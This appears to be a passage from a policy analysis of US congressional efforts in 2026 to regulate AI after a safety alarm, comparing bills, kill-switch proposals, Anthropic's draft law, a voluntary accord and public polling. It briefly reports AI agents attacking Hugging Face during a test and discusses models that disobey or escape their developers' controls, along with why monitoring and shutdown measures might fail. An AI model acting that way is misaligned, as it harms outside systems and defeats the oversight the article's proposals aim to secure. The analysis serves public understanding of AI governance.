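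Other members stressed the danger of rogue systems. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed standards to help organisations identify every AI agent on their networks and cut off a suspicious one. Mark Warner of Virginia and two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced a bill whose title is broad enough to cover almost any danger. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

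Two further proposals came in October. On 7 October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework, which MeriTalk summarised. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill.

| Proposal | Harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune (talks) | Catastrophic risks, with nuclear and biological weapons as the usual examples | Duty of care; testing with government experts; power to block a release, subject to the courts |
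| Hawley and Blumenthal | Rogue agents that attack websites and infrastructure | Federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI |
| Lieu and Moran | Systems or agents that go rogue | Developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system |
| Kennedy | An AI system that improves itself beyond human control | A kill switch that the company operates |
| Lawler and Gottheimer | Rogue agents on an organisation's network | Standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off agents |
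| Warner, Schatz and Kim | No single harm in the title | Risk management and security |
| Cantwell | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological threats; loss of control; agents that escape testing | Federal standards; continuous testing; outside audits before release; incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons; a model that evades its developer's controls; cyberattacks | Independent evaluation; a judge can suspend a model that poses an imminent risk |
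| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence that people cannot control | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI |

The licensing framework that Mitt Romney and three other senators published in 2024 left out loss of control, but two years later most of these proposals include it. Biological weapons still come first in the Senate talks and in Anthropic's draft, and Cantwell lists them alongside loss of control. Sponsors of the bills on rogue agents and kill switches based their arguments on loss of control instead.

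Hardly anyone proposed a law aimed at extinction itself. Sanders came closest, and even he told the Senate that the problem was a technology that "we cannot control". Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone. Legislators turned this into a warning about machines that disobey, which they could do because they had seen some disobey. This framing also gave them remedies that a committee could draft, which extinction alone does not.

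The remedies mostly fit the harms, as Entman's idea of framing would predict. Tests before release are meant to keep criminals from building weapons with a chatbot, and a way to stop a machine is meant for cases where it ignores instructions. Testing and auditing are proposed for both kinds of harm, which may be why so many of the broader proposals include them. Almost none of the remedies address unemployment. Cantwell wanted protection for workers and human oversight of AI in hiring, but members who cared most about jobs put their ideas in separate bills.

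### Whether the remedies would have worked in July

The kill switch was the most popular idea of the autumn, probably because it is easy to understand. Sanders's allies spoke in favour of one, as did Republicans such as Kennedy and Jimmy Patronis of Florida and, earlier, Trump. Lieu told CNN that if people could not turn off rogue systems, they might as well go to a South Pacific island "and wait for the apocalypse".

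A switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack had ended, so even a perfect switch would not have stopped it. A switch also cannot shut down a copy of a model that has left the developer's computers. Close monitoring of the test and a rule requiring the company to report a breach at once would have been more useful against an attack like the one in July. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme and Cantwell's incident reports are closer to this, but they are harder to show on television than a red button.

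Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Developers could choose and pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

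Much depends on the word "imminent". A model that makes it moderately easier to produce a virus might never pose an imminent risk, because the attack would depend on a person who had not yet decided to carry it out. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business may also hesitate to use the word, even if no single payment depends on the finding. The draft would forbid any other federal body from suspending a model. Anthropic had a particular interest in that clause because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

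The draft would override some state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other leading developers had offered but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Stalled talks and a voluntary accord

In the first week of the alarm, Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said, "This is so straightforward." He contrasted AI with the federal deficit, which would take decades and great political courage to fix, and he thought everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation. His optimism resembles the enthusiasm Downs described in his second stage.

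On 11 September, three days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was nearly gone. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now", and in the House, at least, it was open for about nine days.

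The Senate talks had stopped by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would take up a bill before the election. Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the few weeks between the election and the new Congress. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on the text.

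None of the negotiators fully explained what had divided them, but each part of the bill gave somebody a reason to object. A power to block models would worry companies and the White House, and an override of state laws would worry members from states with such laws. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had everyone's attention and there were more than enough proposals, but the political conditions were poor. Trump had said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill even if it passed. A Republican with doubts could reasonably decide that supporting the bill was not worth the risk.

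On 29 September six chief executives signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Their companies would set up internal safety controls and let outside auditors assess them. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to the business channel NDTV Profit. AP noted that the accord did not rule out future regulation.

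The talks had already stalled, so the accord did not cause them to fail, but it probably made doing nothing more easier to defend for a while. It resembles the remedies that survived from earlier scares, since officials had also acted on recombinant DNA without waiting for Congress. But in the 1970s the National Institutes of Health could cut off a laboratory's grant, and the accord has no such penalty. The accord's value depends on whether the auditors publish what they find and whether a company ever delays a product because of it.

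### What the public thought

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled American adults in September about the pace of AI development in the United States and published the results on 8 October. Sixty-four per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

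The alarm does not appear to have caused this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent already held that view in February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Among those who gave an opinion, three in four chose "too quickly". The two questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but they give no sign that public concern rose between February and September, when Congress began to behave differently.

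In the same poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow (2026) put both findings directly under the title of *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as that important, which suggests that Johnson's argument appealed to a minority, though Republicans were more receptive to it than Democrats.

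People can call every goal on such a list very important, so these answers measure concern but are a poor guide to salience. They still weaken the idea that voters care about jobs but regard loss of control as science fiction. A Minnesota truck driver the reporters interviewed named his job as his main worry and then brought up *The Terminator*.

About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. A party that took up the issue might therefore gain from it, but voters had no strong reason yet to believe that either party would do so.

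### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 in the House, with a few seats still undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. The poll gave Democrats a reason to claim a mandate on AI, although it did not show which part of the subject voters cared about.

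The new majorities end Republican leaders' control of the agenda, but the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto remain obstacles. To override a veto, Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A strict bill that Democrats write alone can therefore pass the House but not the Senate.

That makes the fate of the FRONTIER Act a useful early sign. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require more incident reports, and audits of companies that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the Senate negotiators and Anthropic wanted to override some stronger laws too. The disagreement resembles the one over recombinant DNA in 1977, when Harvard wanted a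 federal law mainly to escape stricter local rules. It has become more pressing because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and may pass laws there sooner than Congress can.

Democrats also disagreed about who should do the work. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a select committee on AI and admitted that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything" since Schumer's forums of 2023, according to WFTV. Some of the incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because they would lose part of their jurisdiction. Cruz also objected. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer had not taken a position.

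A new committee would solve a problem, since AI affects national security, energy, employment and consumer protection, and different committees handle each. But it might take up a year of hearings, or come to promote the industry, as the joint committee on nuclear power did.

On 4 December, AP found several bills and drafts circulating but no consensus on what a final law should include. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and some members still wanted a kill switch. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats match their proposals to a framework the White House had sent Congress in March, which covered children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. This might avoid a veto, but it would leave out almost everything that had frightened members in September.

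### Whether attention has fallen

Three months is too short to say that the alarm is over, and the evidence is mixed. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to brief Congress quickly whenever an AI system malfunctions. In the first week of December, Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The group Irreplaceable began spending at least $1 million on advertisements and organising for a halt to the most advanced AI development, in a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for all leading developers, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier.

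Reporters and committee chairs, however, had turned to another story. In late October The New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the company's directors. By early December he was testifying to both chambers, and Democrats were promising to investigate how the administration had approved chip sales to China.

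The Nvidia affair only partly fits Downs's account of one issue displacing another, because it is also about AI. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts used it to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves, an argument against the September accord as much as against Nvidia. But the affair shifted discussion in Congress from the danger of a machine escaping its developer to the danger of a foreign rival obtaining American chips.

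The second danger was much easier to legislate on. Members had several bills on chip exports ready and could attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to it. If this Congress passes any significant AI measure before it ends on 3 January, it will probably be one that keeps American chips out of China.
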